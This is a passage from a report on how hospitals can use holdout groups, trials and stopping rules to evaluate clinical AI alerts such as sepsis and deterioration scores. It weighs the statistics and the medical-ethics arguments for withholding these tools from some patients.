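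Regulators mainly ask for monitoring. According to Fosset and colleagues, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) expects continuous local monitoring after a product reaches the market and accepts a Predetermined Change Control Plan, in which a manufacturer specifies the updates it intends to make. The requirements they list for these plans and for high-risk health tools under the European Union's AI Act are limits on changes, documentation of intended updates and continuing oversight. None of the requirements they describe includes an unexposed comparison group, but their summary of the rules is too brief to show whether a regulator could demand one for a particular product. Even basic monitoring may be missing in practice. Odeh-Couvertier and colleagues cite a finding that more than 90% of FDA-approved AI tools lack prospective surveillance.

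### Brief random tests

A hospital that rejects a lasting holdout might still accept a short experiment to test whether predictions change outcomes. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose assigning predictions to cases at random and comparing the outcomes. If outcomes differ between cases labelled "high risk" and "low risk", the label must have caused the difference. Comparing cases labelled by a real model would not work, because the two groups would already differ in risk.

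For the simplest case, they estimate the number of patients needed in each group as

N = 3.84 × [2(*a* + *b*) − (*a* + *b*)²] / [2(*a* − *b*)²]

Here *a* and *b* are the outcome rates under the two predictions, and 3.84 is the cut-off for statistical significance at the 5% level. With rates of 20% and 10%, N is about 98. At that size the expected difference only just reaches significance, so the test would miss the effect about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting it requires about twice as many patients. With rates of 20% and 19%, N rises to about 12,000. Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term "regions of indistinguishability" for combinations of rates that a test with a given number of patients cannot tell apart. A brief test can therefore detect a large performative effect, but a negative result is only weak evidence against a small one.

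The test can also miss effects that cancel out. If a label helps some patients and harms others equally, the overall rates match. Gower-Winter and Krempl therefore warn that their test can detect performative effects but cannot prove their absence.

The method was designed for use before deployment and tested on simulated effects and on data from an online clothes shop, where an item's position on the page served as the "prediction". Using random predictions in a hospital would mean telling staff that some very sick patients are at low risk. Hiding a random share of genuine alerts for a few weeks would answer much the same question without giving anyone false information. It would also create an unexposed group, though only a temporary one.

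### When a substitute is good enough

Without an unexposed group, an effect is easier to establish when it is much larger than the changes that happen anyway. In the English sepsis study by Honeyford and colleagues, apparent reductions of up to 12% in the odds of death mostly disappeared after adjustment. A 15% fall in deaths in a before-and-after study is not much larger, so it is weak evidence that a tool saves lives. NYU Langone could tell without a trial that removing the dismiss button made its flu vaccine alert fire far less often, because the effect was immediate and large and no other change was likely to have produced it.

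Threshold comparisons are the most trustworthy substitute when the software applies a strict cut-off, staff cannot manipulate the score, and the outcome is not itself a staff decision. They are particularly useful for deciding whether to raise or lower the threshold. A staggered rollout can also be informative if many sites start at different times over a long period, for reasons unrelated to their patients, such as the supplier's installation schedule. A rollout across three hospitals with little overlap does not meet these conditions.

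Comparing alerts that staff acted on with alerts they ignored gives a biased estimate of the tool's effect, and including more patients makes that estimate more precise but no less biased. The records are still useful for finding where the response to alerts fails, for example on night shifts.

A hospital can reasonably pause a tool on weaker evidence than it would need to claim a benefit. If deaths rise sharply after an update, the hospital should not wait for a trial before restoring the previous version. The greater danger is harm that monitoring cannot distinguish from ordinary illness. In the kidney alert trial, only the comparison with patients whose alerts were hidden revealed the excess deaths at the two non-teaching hospitals.

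For retraining, the substitutes offer even less. Patients just below a threshold, for example, say little about the risks of those far above it.

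## Is it permissible to withhold the tool?

A hospital that needs better evidence than these substitutes provide has to withhold the tool from some patients. Suppose a patient's sepsis score crosses the alert threshold at 2 a.m. The software has already calculated the score and could show it with no extra work, but the patient was randomly assigned to the holdout group, so the software stores the alert without showing it. A nurse on the ward would have responded to the alert at once, but nobody sees it, and by morning the patient is in intensive care.

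The objection to holdouts is that withholding the tool is wrong however useful the resulting records are. The hospital had information that could have helped the patient and kept it from the staff providing care, in order to benefit later patients. Neither the patient nor the nurse had any say. In the earlier example of 1,000 flagged patients, hiding 200 alerts meant that about 20 people deteriorated who would otherwise have stayed well. People in a drug trial, by contrast, usually know they are in one and have agreed to the risks.

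Part of this objection depends on whether the warning would have helped, but the complaint about using patients without their agreement applies even if nobody knows.

### Four principles, three kinds of holdout

Chislett and colleagues assess holdouts against four standard principles of medical ethics: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), autonomy and justice. They consider holdouts of randomly chosen patients, of randomly chosen clusters such as hospitals or districts, and of volunteers.

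| | Random patients | Random clusters | Volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beneficence | Held-out patients lose a useful score, but later patients get a more accurate one | As for random patients, though doctors can still use everything available at their site | Patients give up the score knowingly, but an unrepresentative sample makes the next score worse |
| Non-maleficence | Acceptable only if going without the score does little harm | As for random patients | As for random patients, because consent does not excuse serious harm |
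| Autonomy | Patients keep all their treatment options but have no say over the score | As for random patients | Patients choose, and can change their minds |
| Justice | No group systematically bears more of the burden | Care depends on where people live, and some groups may bear more of the burden | Some groups may volunteer more often or feel pressure to do so |

Withholding the tool also raises a concern about honesty, because a patient who has never heard of the holdout may reasonably assume that the doctor has seen every available score.

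Chislett and colleagues suggest that assigning the tool by cluster may offer an ethical safeguard, since everyone at a site receives the same care. But this only shifts the inequality from patients within a hospital to patients at different hospitals. It can also increase the number of people who go without the tool, because the design effect means a larger sample is needed.

Data from volunteers are poorly suited to retraining the tool, because volunteers differ from other patients. Volunteers are more useful for evaluation than Chislett and colleagues suggest. If investigators randomise only patients who have agreed to take part, the two groups are comparable, although the result may not apply to patients who refused.

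### SPARRA and the Epic Sepsis Model

Chislett and colleagues reach opposite conclusions about withholding two real tools. SPARRA, the Scottish score that predicts emergency hospital admissions over the coming year, is recalculated every month, and family doctors may use it to decide who needs closer follow-up. Because the outcome is not imminent and the score is one consideration among many, withholding it would probably do little immediate harm, so a holdout could be acceptable.

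The Epic Sepsis Model calculates a hospital patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and alerts staff automatically. The patients it monitors are already ill, and a missed case can kill within hours. Chislett and colleagues argue that asking such patients for consent would be unethical because of their condition. They conclude that a holdout, with or without consent, could be a "gross violation" of research ethics.

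That second verdict depends on an assumption stated early in the paper, that patients generally benefit from more accurate models and that a good enough score gives doctors new information. The purpose of an evaluation is to test that assumption. A hospital that accepted the verdict in advance could not have run MetroHealth's trial, which provides some of the best evidence for Epic's sepsis alert.

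The harm a holdout does depends on how often the alert changes care and whether the change helps, as well as on the severity of sepsis. If staff have usually recognised sepsis before the alert fires, hiding the alert does little harm, even though the disease is deadly. If the alert itself does harm, as the kidney alert may have done at two hospitals, hiding it protects patients.

The argument against withholding a tool is more persuasive when the goal is to collect retraining data than when it is to evaluate the tool. Once a hospital has good evidence that a sepsis alert saves lives, withholding it only to collect records the alert hasn't influenced means accepting some avoidable deaths.

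### Equipoise before and after a benefit is shown

Researchers usually justify random assignment by equipoise, meaning real uncertainty among experts about which of two options is better for patients. If nobody knows whether an alert helps, a patient who goes without it has not received care known to be worse.

Chislett and colleagues doubt that equipoise can justify a lasting holdout. If acting on the score has proved better than usual care, there is no equipoise, and if it has proved no better, the hospital has no reason to use the score. They accept that equipoise may exist from when a hospital first deploys a tool until it establishes whether the tool works.

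That period can last for years, and wide adoption by itself is not evidence of benefit. The Ottawa Statement, a set of 15 recommendations from 2012 on the ethics of cluster trials, says that a trial must not deprive its comparison group of *effective* care they would otherwise have had. An alert already running on every ward is care they would otherwise have had, but its effectiveness may still be unknown.

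Goldstein, du Toit and colleagues (2025), in *Gaps in the Ottawa Statement on the Ethical Design and Conduct*, quote Horn and colleagues on the resulting dilemma. If every policy becomes the standard of care once someone introduces it, nobody can study existing policies that lack good evidence. If a lack of good evidence always creates equipoise, researchers could withhold policies that clearly protect people. The sensible course lies between these positions. The decision to withhold a tool should depend heavily on the evidence about its effects and not at all on how long a hospital has used it.

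There can also be real doubt about whether something that works elsewhere will work in a new setting, which *Developing the ethics of implementation research in health* (Gopichandran, Luyckx and colleagues, 2016) describes as contextual equipoise. For example, a hospital with no response team at night has good reason to doubt that it would get the same results as one with a team on call around the clock. But no two hospitals are identical, so this argument could justify withholding a proven tool forever. Investigators should therefore have to name the difference that might change the result.

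Equipoise is also a matter of degree. Suppose 10% of flagged patients die without an alert, and experts think there is a 70% chance that the alert lowers this rate to 7% and a 30% chance that it raises the rate to 13%. The profession is divided, so a trial would probably count as ethical. But a patient would still rather have the alert, because on these odds it lowers the risk of death by an average of 1.2 percentage points.

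A trial that hid this alert for 2,000 of 4,000 flagged patients would cause an expected 24 additional deaths. If the alert were harmful, the trial would have about an 85% chance of detecting the harm, and switching the alert off would save 600 of the next 20,000 flagged patients. Given a 30% chance that the alert is harmful and an 85% chance of detecting it, the trial would save about 150 of those patients in expectation. If the alert were equally likely to help or harm, withholding it during the trial would cause no additional deaths on average.

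Equipoise therefore limits the burden a trial places on any one patient, and the benefit to later patients justifies that burden. When good evidence shows that the tool helps, each held-out patient can expect to lose more by going without it, and further evaluation becomes less valuable. A holdout kept only for retraining then needs a different justification.

### Can refusing a holdout be the worse choice?

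Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues admit that a holdout looks ethically dubious, but argue that in many circumstances it is unethical *not* to use one. Without a holdout, everyone whose doctor relies on the score eventually suffers as it becomes less accurate, whereas a holdout limits most of the harm to a small group. They put that harm at about 41 extra cases in the pre-eclampsia example.

Two of these researchers, Louis Aslett and James Liley, also wrote the ethics paper with Chislett, which is more cautious. They agree there that a holdout may produce the best total outcome, but say that this may not be reason enough to use one, particularly without consent. They also point out that hospitals cannot avoid the problem by leaving a score alone, because that conflicts with at least one ethical principle, as does updating it, with or without a holdout.

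The argument from total outcomes is most convincing when the people who go without the tool are the same people who later benefit from its improvement. Someone in Scotland whose SPARRA score is withheld this year may live for decades with the more accurate scores that follow, but a patient who dies of sepsis while a tool is withheld cannot benefit from a later version. The argument also requires someone to use the holdout group's records to improve the model, so a hospital whose supplier never retrains on local data cannot justify a holdout this way.

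### Delay compared with denial

Prost, Binik and colleagues conclude in *Logistic, ethical, and political dimensions of stepped wedge trials* that stepped-wedge trials, in which every site eventually gets the tool, need equipoise just as much as other trials do. They found no ethical argument that makes it acceptable to deprive people temporarily of something effective if depriving them altogether would be wrong. Many researchers regard a stepped-wedge rollout as kinder than a permanent holdout because no site is permanently denied the tool, and 13 of 31 articles on such trials justified the design partly for this reason.

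For hospital patients, delaying an alert is almost the same as denying it, because a patient who spends a week on the ward before the alert is switched on never gets it. *Ethical issues in the design and conduct of stepped-wedge cluster randomized trials* (Joag, Ambrosio and colleagues, 2019) makes the same point about a maternity programme in Guatemala. Every district eventually received the programme, but women who gave birth before their district's turn did not.

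Defenders of the design reply that when sites cannot all start at once, random order is a fair way to decide who waits. Prost and colleagues do not accept that fairness can replace equipoise, because it does not protect patients from being deprived of something that works. Their position is too strict where a shortage of trainers causes the wait, because randomising the order then changes which patients wait but not how many.

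The reply fails when the trial causes the delay. Suppose trainers could prepare 15 wards a month, so that 45 wards would all start within three months. Their combined wait would be 45 ward-months. If investigators start only five wards a month to get more steps for their analysis, the total rises to 180 ward-months, and the study causes 135 of them. Justifying that added delay requires equipoise, as in any other trial. If a technician can switch on an alert everywhere in an afternoon, the study causes the entire delay.

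A random order is not always the fairest. Joag and colleagues describe a trial of a mental health programme in India in which local officials and community leaders chose the first group of villages and the investigators randomised the rest. A hospital group could similarly give the tool first to a site with an urgent need. Analysts would then have to exclude that site from the randomised comparison, a substantial loss in a trial of four hospitals but a small one in a trial of 45 wards.

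Prost and colleagues think the better arguments for the design are practical and political, such as making sites more willing to take part. These are good reasons to choose it, but they do not make the wait harmless.

### Consent

Asking each patient for permission would answer much of the original objection, but it is hard to combine with suppressing alerts. If investigators approach a patient because an alert has fired, staff may learn that the patient is at high risk. Asking everyone on admission avoids this, but if only 8% of patients trigger an alert, as in the South Korean study, investigators would have to explain their own study to more than ten patients for each one who does.

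Investigators therefore usually seek a waiver of consent. *Design, implementation, and inferential issues associated with clinical trials* (Leviton and Loddenkemper, 2023) summarises the American rules. An ethics board may waive consent if the study poses no more than minimal risk, the waiver does not harm patients' rights or welfare, and obtaining consent is impracticable. The Ottawa Statement has similar conditions and compares minimal risk to the risks of daily life.

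Whether hiding an alert poses minimal risk depends on the comparison. Held-out patients lose nothing relative to the care the hospital gave before it bought the tool, but they may lose a warning of cardiac arrest that other current patients would get. A hospital that has publicly claimed its alert saves lives will have trouble convincing an ethics board that hiding it carries almost no risk. A waiver of consent is easier to defend before the tool goes live, when everyone receives usual care and the benefit is unproven.

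Official guidance on these questions is incomplete. Goldstein and colleagues identified 24 gaps in the 2012 Ottawa Statement, including when a trial poses minimal risk, when an opt-out is enough and how equipoise applies to existing policies. An update is being prepared. Goldstein, Shaw and colleagues (2026) note in *Identifying ethical issues in stepped-wedge cluster randomized trials* that the 2012 version was still the only international ethics guidance specific to cluster trials. They reviewed 160 stepped-wedge trials from 2016 to 2022. Of the 135 that reported on patients' consent, 55 (41%) did not obtain it, and 13 of those gave no reason.

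A hospital director's permission does not replace individual consent. The Ottawa Statement says that people in charge of a cluster can agree for it to take part but cannot consent for the individuals in it.

Clinicians may need protection too. The Ottawa Statement requires their consent, or a waiver, when they are participants in the research, and a trial that controls what appears on their screens arguably makes them participants. According to Goldstein and colleagues, some ethicists think professionals should not be able to decline easily, because improving care is part of their job. Others reply that research can harm staff by exposing poor performance. Hidden alerts carry this risk because the stored log could show which doctors missed problems that the software detected. Investigators can reduce the risk by keeping the log from managers who assess staff.

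### Research or quality improvement

A hospital may avoid some of these requirements by calling its holdout a quality improvement project. Joag and colleagues note that a rollout may not need ethical review, consent or registration if it counts as local service improvement. They consider a rollout research if it aims to produce evidence for use elsewhere, which they believe most stepped-wedge trials do.

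A study's purpose is a poor guide to how much protection patients need. If two hospitals each hide one sepsis alert in ten, one to publish the results and the other only to decide whether to renew its licence for the tool, their held-out patients face the same risk. Goldstein and colleagues describe a similar dispute about government health programmes. Watson and colleagues would limit ethical review to the activities that researchers control, such as collecting data. Weijer and Taljaard reply that review exists to protect participants, and that random assignment affects their interests even if the government would have introduced the programme anyway.

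The second view suits clinical alerts better. When NYU Langone tested two wordings of a flu vaccine reminder, every nurse still saw a reminder, so a light review was reasonable. Hiding a deterioration alert from staff could affect whether a patient survives, so an independent committee should review that kind of evaluation, whatever the hospital calls it.

### What surveys of public attitudes show

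Even a well-justified holdout may anger people. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies in which 5,873 participants judged an organisation that introduced policy A for everyone, introduced policy B for everyone, or ran an experiment assigning A or B at random. Participants often approved of either policy but disapproved of the experiment.

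Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, argue that this pattern can arise even if nobody dislikes experiments. Suppose 30% of diners cannot eat dairy and another 30% cannot eat peanuts. A dairy dessert and a peanut dessert are each unacceptable to 30%, but an experiment that serves one or the other at random is unacceptable to 60%. Researchers should therefore compare the experiment with the option each person likes less.

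Most participants in Meyer and colleagues' studies had rated only one option, so Dietvorst and colleagues used statistics to pair answers from different people. Across seven of the nine scenarios, the average rating was 3.48 for the experiment and 3.44 for the less popular policy, so there was no sign of aversion to experiments as such.

Under the same analysis, aversion remained in the other two scenarios, both about medical care. In one, a hospital director reminds doctors how to prevent deadly infections with posters, badges, or one of the two chosen at random. Dietvorst and colleagues consider this scenario flawed because only the experimental version reveals that the director has two potentially life-saving measures and gives each doctor just one. In the other, a doctor randomly gives patients one of two blood pressure drugs, apparently without oversight.

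In a holdout, patients would object to the supposed flaw itself, which is that the hospital withholds a potentially life-saving measure from some people. Hospitals should expect objections whether the public dislikes randomisation or withholding.

Later studies have not ended the dispute. *Is randomization repugnant?* (2020) reports five studies by Heck, Chabris and colleagues in which the same people judged both the policies and the experiment. People often disapproved of the experiment even though they approved of the policies it compared. Mazar and colleagues later replicated one of the original experiments but concluded from six modified versions that the aversion was neither general nor robust. In *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon* (2023), Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli reply that the modified versions changed several things at once, including the number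 of hospitals participants judged and the questions they answered.

Reactions to posters and blood pressure drugs are only a rough guide to how patients would react to a hidden AI warning. A survey about hidden warnings should describe what care the comparison group still receives and state whether anyone knows that the tool works. Respondents who believe the alert is proven will be judging a different study from the one the hospital proposes.

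Public opinion alone does not determine whether a holdout is ethical. Meyer (2019), in a talk also titled *Objecting to Experiments that Compare Two Unobjectionable Policies or Treatments*, argues that health systems often have an ethical obligation to experiment, because they control the means of finding out what their policies do. But Chislett and colleagues warn that holdouts without consent could damage trust in the health system. Patients who discover a secret holdout may avoid care or refuse to share their records, which would harm both them and later research.

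### Safeguards and their cost in evidence

Hospitals can make a holdout less risky in several ways, most of which reduce what it can show.

The simplest way to withhold the tool from fewer patients is to hide a smaller share of alerts. Suppose a trial needs 1,000 flagged patients if it hides the alerts for half of them. If it hides one in ten, it needs about 2,780 patients for the same precision and takes nearly three times as long, but only 278 patients go without an alert instead of 500.

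A hospital can also exempt the highest-risk alerts from withholding. Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients are expected to deteriorate, including 50 of the 100 with the highest scores. Exempting those 100 removes a tenth of the patients from the comparison but a quarter of the expected events. The trial then cannot show whether the alert helps the sickest patients, and developers have no unexposed records of them for retraining the model. The exemption may also miss patients who need the alert more, since staff often recognise the sickest patients without help but may overlook someone with a moderately high score who looks well. Exemptions are easiest to justify where earlier evidence shows that the alert benefits a particular group.

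Clinicians should always be free to examine a held-out patient, order tests or call for help. This is part of usual care and does not weaken the trial, but letting them reveal the hidden score can. If they do so for 15% of held-out patients, and those patients then receive the full benefit, the measured effect shrinks by 15% and the trial needs about 38% more patients. Analysts must keep these patients in the holdout group, because removing them would leave a group that looked healthier from the start. Developers face a similar problem when they retrain the model. Staff probably reveal scores for the patients who worry them most, so a model retrained without those patients' records could underestimate risk.

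Of the available safeguards, independent safety review offers the best balance of protection and burden. A committee that does not run the trial can see outcomes in both groups while the investigators remain unaware of them. Goldstein and colleagues cite a recommendation to have one whenever a cluster trial could produce major differences in illness or death. Repeated checks make false alarms more likely, and five checks at the usual 5% threshold raise the chance of wrongly finding a difference to about 14%. The committee can prevent this increase by requiring stronger evidence at each check, though real harm may then take longer to confirm. It should also examine each hospital's results separately, unlike the kidney trial's board, which saw only combined results.

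Public notice addresses the objection that the study is secret, but patients still haven't been asked for permission. Posters, admission papers and the hospital's website can explain that the software hides some alerts at random, why it does so, and what care everyone still receives. Leviton and Loddenkemper cite a survey in which more than two-thirds of American adults were interested in being told about research that used their identifiable health information. Rethinking Clinical Trials, a website about trials within ordinary care, suggests telling patients that nobody knows which option is better and asking them to help find out. A hospital can honestly say this only while nobody knows whether showing or hiding the alerts is better.

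Telling patients about the holdout does little to weaken the evidence, as long as it does not reveal whose alerts are hidden. Letting them opt out weakens it more. If patients can opt out before random assignment, the groups remain comparable, but the results and the retraining records represent only those who stayed. If patients opt out after learning that they are in the holdout, the most worried or best informed may leave only that group, which would make the comparison unfair.

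## How long a holdout can last

A holdout has to last until enough patients have passed through it to answer the hospital's question. Suppose a hospital system has 60,000 eligible admissions a year. Without an alert 5.0% of these patients die, and managers hope that the alert will lower this to 4.5%. The total number of patients they need is roughly

N = 7.85 × p(1 − p) / [h(1 − h) × d²]

Here p is the average of the two death rates (0.0475), d is the difference between them (0.005), and h is the share of patients held out. The constant 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a two-sided test at the 5% level.

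| Share held out | Patients held out | Patients exposed | Time needed | Deaths the alert would have prevented in the holdout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 28,400 | 28,400 | 11 months | 142 |
| 20% | 17,800 | 71,000 | 18 months | 89 |
| 10% | 15,800 | 142,000 | 32 months | 79 |
| 5% | 15,000 | 284,000 | 5 years | 75 |
| 1% | 14,300 | 1,420,000 | 24 years | 72 |

Holding out 10% of patients instead of 50% almost halves the number of avoidable deaths. Shrinking the holdout further prevents hardly any more deaths, because the trial still needs at least 14,200 held-out patients and takes longer to reach that number.

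If the alert does harm, a small holdout is more dangerous than an equal split. An alert that raised mortality by half a percentage point would cause about 142 deaths before the trial ended if the groups were equal. With one patient in ten held out, it would cause about 710, because five times as many people would be exposed. An equal split therefore makes sense until some evidence suggests that the tool helps, after which a small holdout makes more sense.

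These times assume that the hospital randomises individual patients. If it holds out whole wards and the design effect is 2, the equal split takes 23 months and the one-in-ten holdout more than five years. Larger effects take much less time to detect. With equal groups, the hospital could detect a fall from 5.0% to 4.0% in under three months.

### How long comparisons have run

Few published comparisons have lasted the 32 months that a one-in-ten holdout would need in this example. The longest in this report tested the Anesthesiology Control Tower, a remote support service for operating rooms at Barnes-Jewish Hospital in St Louis, Missouri. *An Intraoperative Telemedicine Program to Improve Perioperative Quality Measures* (King, Gregory and colleagues, 2023) reports the pilot, and King, Fritz and colleagues (2025) report the main trial.

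| Comparison | Who went without the tool | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenyan assistant (Korom and colleagues) | Half the clinicians at each clinic | January to April 2025 | Just under 3 months |
| SmartAlert (Liang and colleagues) | A control group on eight hospital units | August 2024 to March 2025 | 7 months |
| VITAL-MD (Kim and colleagues) | Hospitals waiting to start | April 2025 to March 2026 | 12 months |
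| SCREEN (Arabi and colleagues) | Wards waiting to start | October 2019 to July 2021 | 22 months |
| Control Tower pilot (King and colleagues) | Operating rooms chosen at random each day | April 2017 to June 2019 | 27 months |
| Control Tower main trial (King and colleagues) | Operating rooms chosen at random each day | July 2019 to January 2023 | 43 months |

In both stepped-wedge trials, the unexposed group ended before the trial did, after less than ten months in VITAL-MD and about 20 months in SCREEN.

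The pilot and main trial together covered nearly six years, with interruptions. Published examples of health systems that routinely keep a permanent unexposed group outside a trial are hard to find, though some systems may have one without reporting it.

### The Anesthesiology Control Tower

From the control tower, an anaesthesiologist and a research coordinator, sometimes with other staff, watched live data from up to 54 operating rooms. They also saw current alerts and machine-learned predictions of each patient's risk of complications. They reviewed the anaesthetic plans of patients they were worried about, sent recommendations to the operating room and passed on the alerts they considered important. The trial therefore tested a service delivered by people using software, and its result does not show how much the predictions contributed on their own.

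At midnight, the software randomly assigned each operating room to the tower's support or to usual care for the coming day. Tower staff could see the usual-care patients too, but were meant to contact those rooms only if a patient seemed in immediate danger. The analysis included 71,927 operations.

In both groups, 1.8% of patients died within 30 days and 3.2% had respiratory failure. Kidney injury affected 7.0% of patients with the tower and 7.1% without it. Among patients whom intensive care staff checked for delirium, 32.6% had it with the tower and 32.1% without it. The 95% interval for deaths runs from 13% fewer to 16% more with the tower, so a modest benefit or harm remains possible.

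Even a trial this long could not have detected a benefit limited to patients whose clinicians received the tower's advice. After reviewing cases, tower staff sent recommendations for 27% of patients in the supported rooms, and they contacted the room about an alert for 6.5%. In a sample of contacts, clinicians followed the advice about half the time. If the advice reached a third of patients and lowered their risk of death by a tenth, overall mortality would fall from 1.80% to 1.74%. Detecting that difference would require about 760,000 operations in each group, which would take about 75 years at the hospital's pace.

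Contamination may also have hidden a benefit. The same anaesthetists worked in supported and unsupported rooms and received frequent messages about common problems, and many took shifts in the tower. King and colleagues think this probably improved care in both groups. They had planned to check for this by comparing outcomes before and after the service began, but the pandemic and changes to the record system prevented it. If a hospital reassigns the same staff every day for years, all of them will eventually have been exposed to the tool, and the comparison will measure only what the tool adds on the day it is used.

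The tower also changed while investigators were testing it. During the pilot, its staff moved from telephoning about alerts towards sending written reviews of whole cases. A new record system arrived in 2018, and the investigators discarded nearly four months of data around the change. Afterwards the software produced almost six times as many alerts, but tower staff contacted the operating room about a smaller share of supported patients (10.6%, down from 15.1%). The investigators found no improvement in patients' temperature or blood sugar after surgery, but this result averages over two rather different services.

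*The Anesthesiology Control Tower*, a page from AHRQ, the American health research agency that funded the early work, describes the technology as fully integrated into all of the university's operating rooms before the main trial had tested its effect on patients. Installing it everywhere did not end the comparison, because the software could still randomly select which rooms would receive advice.

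### What ends or spoils a holdout

Evidence of benefit is the best reason to end a holdout, but regulatory clearance and payment can make one hard to justify before that evidence is strong, even though neither shows that patients do better. *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times* reports a 14-month stepped-wedge trial of software that detects major strokes, at four hospitals in the Houston area. According to the report, randomising individual patients was not feasible because so many professionals treat each stroke, and so quickly, that uncertainty about whether an alert would arrive could have harmed care. The US Food and Drug Administration had already cleared the software, earlier studies had reported improvements, and in 2021 Medicare granted extra payments for this kind of tool.

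A tool can also become standard care on weak evidence. Kim and colleagues note that American medical bodies strongly recommend conventional early warning scores on general wards, although a Cochrane review found that these scores and the response teams they trigger may make little or no difference to cardiac arrests or deaths. The VITAL-MD protocol nonetheless treats withholding such monitoring from patients at risk as unethical. If AI alerts gain the same status, later trials will only be able to compare them with each other.

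The services around a tool may not last either. Two of the six hospitals that the VITAL-MD investigators considered could not take part because they had closed their rapid response systems for financial reasons.

A holdout of wards or clinics weakens gradually as staff who have used the tool move into it. Suppose such staff replace a fifth of a held-out ward's staff each year. After three years, about half the ward's staff will have used the tool. If each of them brings half of the tool's effect, the measured difference shrinks by about a quarter, and the trial needs 1.75 times as many patients to detect it. When individual patients are held out instead, there is no such gradual decline because the staff treating them are exposed from the start.

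When a supplier builds a tool into the record system, its score may appear in patient lists and handover reports as well as in alerts, so hiding the alerts may not hide the score. One such tool is the Epic Deterioration Index, which The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, describes as the most frequently used system of its kind, with unproven efficacy. A hospital that wants to maintain a holdout should secure a contractual right to hide the score everywhere it appears, and check after each upgrade that every display is still hidden.

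Model updates change what the hospital is testing. Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians*, evaluated seven versions of Hyperscribe, which turns recorded consultations into entries in the patient's record. Over the first four versions, changes to instructions and data formats left the median quality score between 83% and 84%. The score rose to about 95% when the developers switched to newer language models. If a hospital had run a two-year holdout spanning that update, the result would combine the effects of the older and newer versions and describe neither well.

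### Stopping rules

Before a holdout starts, investigators should decide what results would end it. In VITAL-MD, an independent safety board reviewed the data when the second, third and fourth hospitals switched. If the adjusted rate of cardiac arrests had risen by more than 50% compared with the same months in earlier years, the board would have held a closed meeting and could then have considered changing or ending the trial.

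This rule gives weak protection. Because it compares patients with those of earlier years, a severe winter could trigger it even if the alert were harmless. A one-third rise in arrests caused by the alert would not trigger it. Hospitals still waiting for the alert would have provided a comparison over the same months, though an imprecise one with only four hospitals. Doctors at each hospital's regular mortality meetings could also report suspected harm to the board at any time.

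The O'Brien–Fleming rule is a common choice for deciding whether to stop a trial early for benefit. It requires very strong evidence at the first review and less at each later one. With four equally spaced reviews, the trial stops if the p-value is below that review's threshold, which is about 0.00005, 0.004, 0.019 and 0.043 respectively. The overall chance of a false positive stays at 5%, and the trial needs only about 2% more patients than one without early reviews.

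In the example at the start of this section, with equal groups and a true fall from 5.0% to 4.5%, the trial has about a one-in-five chance of stopping by the halfway point under this rule, and a slightly better than even chance of stopping by the third review. Stopping early shortens the time that holdout patients go without the tool, but it tends to exaggerate the benefit. The trial would stop at the halfway point only if the observed fall were at least 0.72 percentage points, and the true fall is 0.5.

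The threshold for stopping because of harm can be less strict. The Control Tower trial's safety board met every three months but did no interim analyses of effectiveness. That was reasonable for a low-risk service, but a sepsis alert would need closer monitoring.

Stopping a trial for benefit also ends the collection of unexposed records. Developers who will need to retrain the model should therefore plan what will replace the trial as a source of these records.

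### Small permanent holdouts

A hospital could keep 1% of patients unexposed indefinitely. In the system with 60,000 admissions, that is 600 patients a year, of whom about 30 would die. After a year, the estimate of the alert's effect on mortality would have a margin of error of about 1.7 percentage points either way, too wide to detect an expected benefit of half a point. With 10% held out, the margin would be about 0.6 points.

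Small holdouts are better at showing whether staff still respond to alerts than at measuring the tool's effect on mortality. If staff treat 50% of exposed patients and 30% of held-out patients within an hour, a year's data from a 1% holdout would estimate the 20-point gap to within about four points. A shrinking gap could mean that staff have begun to ignore alerts, or that they now treat everyone promptly. The hospital can tell which by checking which group's rate has changed. Pooling several years of data would make the mortality estimate more precise, but the estimate would be an average over old and new versions of the tool.

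### Rotating the holdout

A hospital can rotate the holdout so that no one group goes without the tool the whole time. With ten wards, it could switch the tool off in a different ward every three months, in random order, so that each ward goes without it for one quarter in two and a half years. The hospital can then compare each ward's results without the tool with the other wards' results in the same months and with its own results at other times.

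The drawback is that every held-out ward has recently used the tool. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with their suggestion to give some clinicians only held-out patients. It works only if the habits those clinicians learn from a score fade before the next period. Such habits can make the measured benefit too small or too large. Suppose mortality was 5.0% before the alert was introduced and is 4.5% with it, a benefit of 0.5 percentage points. If staff have learnt from the alert, mortality might rise to only 4.7% while it is off, and the measured benefit would be 0.2 points. If they have come to depend on it, mortality might rise to 5.2%, and the measured benefit would be 0.7 points.

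Rotating patients in and out of a holdout causes problems when the same patients return. In the Control Tower trial, the main analysis counted only a patient's first operation in any 30 days, so that advice given during one operation would not affect the comparison at the next. For a score that guides long-term care, 30 days would be far too short. A patient who started a drug last year because of a high score may still be taking it when this year's holdout begins. A model retrained on that patient's record would then learn a risk that the drug had already lowered.

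### Brief holdouts before retraining

If the hospital mainly wants clean records, it can give everyone the tool most of the time and hold patients out only shortly before each update. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues use this timing in their model, as in the pre-eclampsia example, and find that the collection period becomes a smaller part of the cycle as the population grows. They add that a fresh holdout could "reset" a score after a sudden disruption, when earlier records no longer describe current patients.

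If developers need 3,000 unexposed records for each update, a health system with 5,000 admissions a month could collect them in about five weeks by hiding the tool for half its patients. It could also compare mortality between the two halves, but the margin of error would be about 1.1 percentage points either way. Measuring a half-point reduction in mortality would take nine or ten such periods, or about a decade if the tool is updated once a year.

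A model retrained only on patients admitted in January may predict poorly for those admitted in July, so a hospital with marked seasonal illness needs to spread the holdout over more of the year. Retraining must also wait until the outcome has had time to occur. For a score that predicts emergency admissions over the next 12 months, such as SPARRA, even the newest usable records are a year old when retraining starts.

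### Switching the tool off at random

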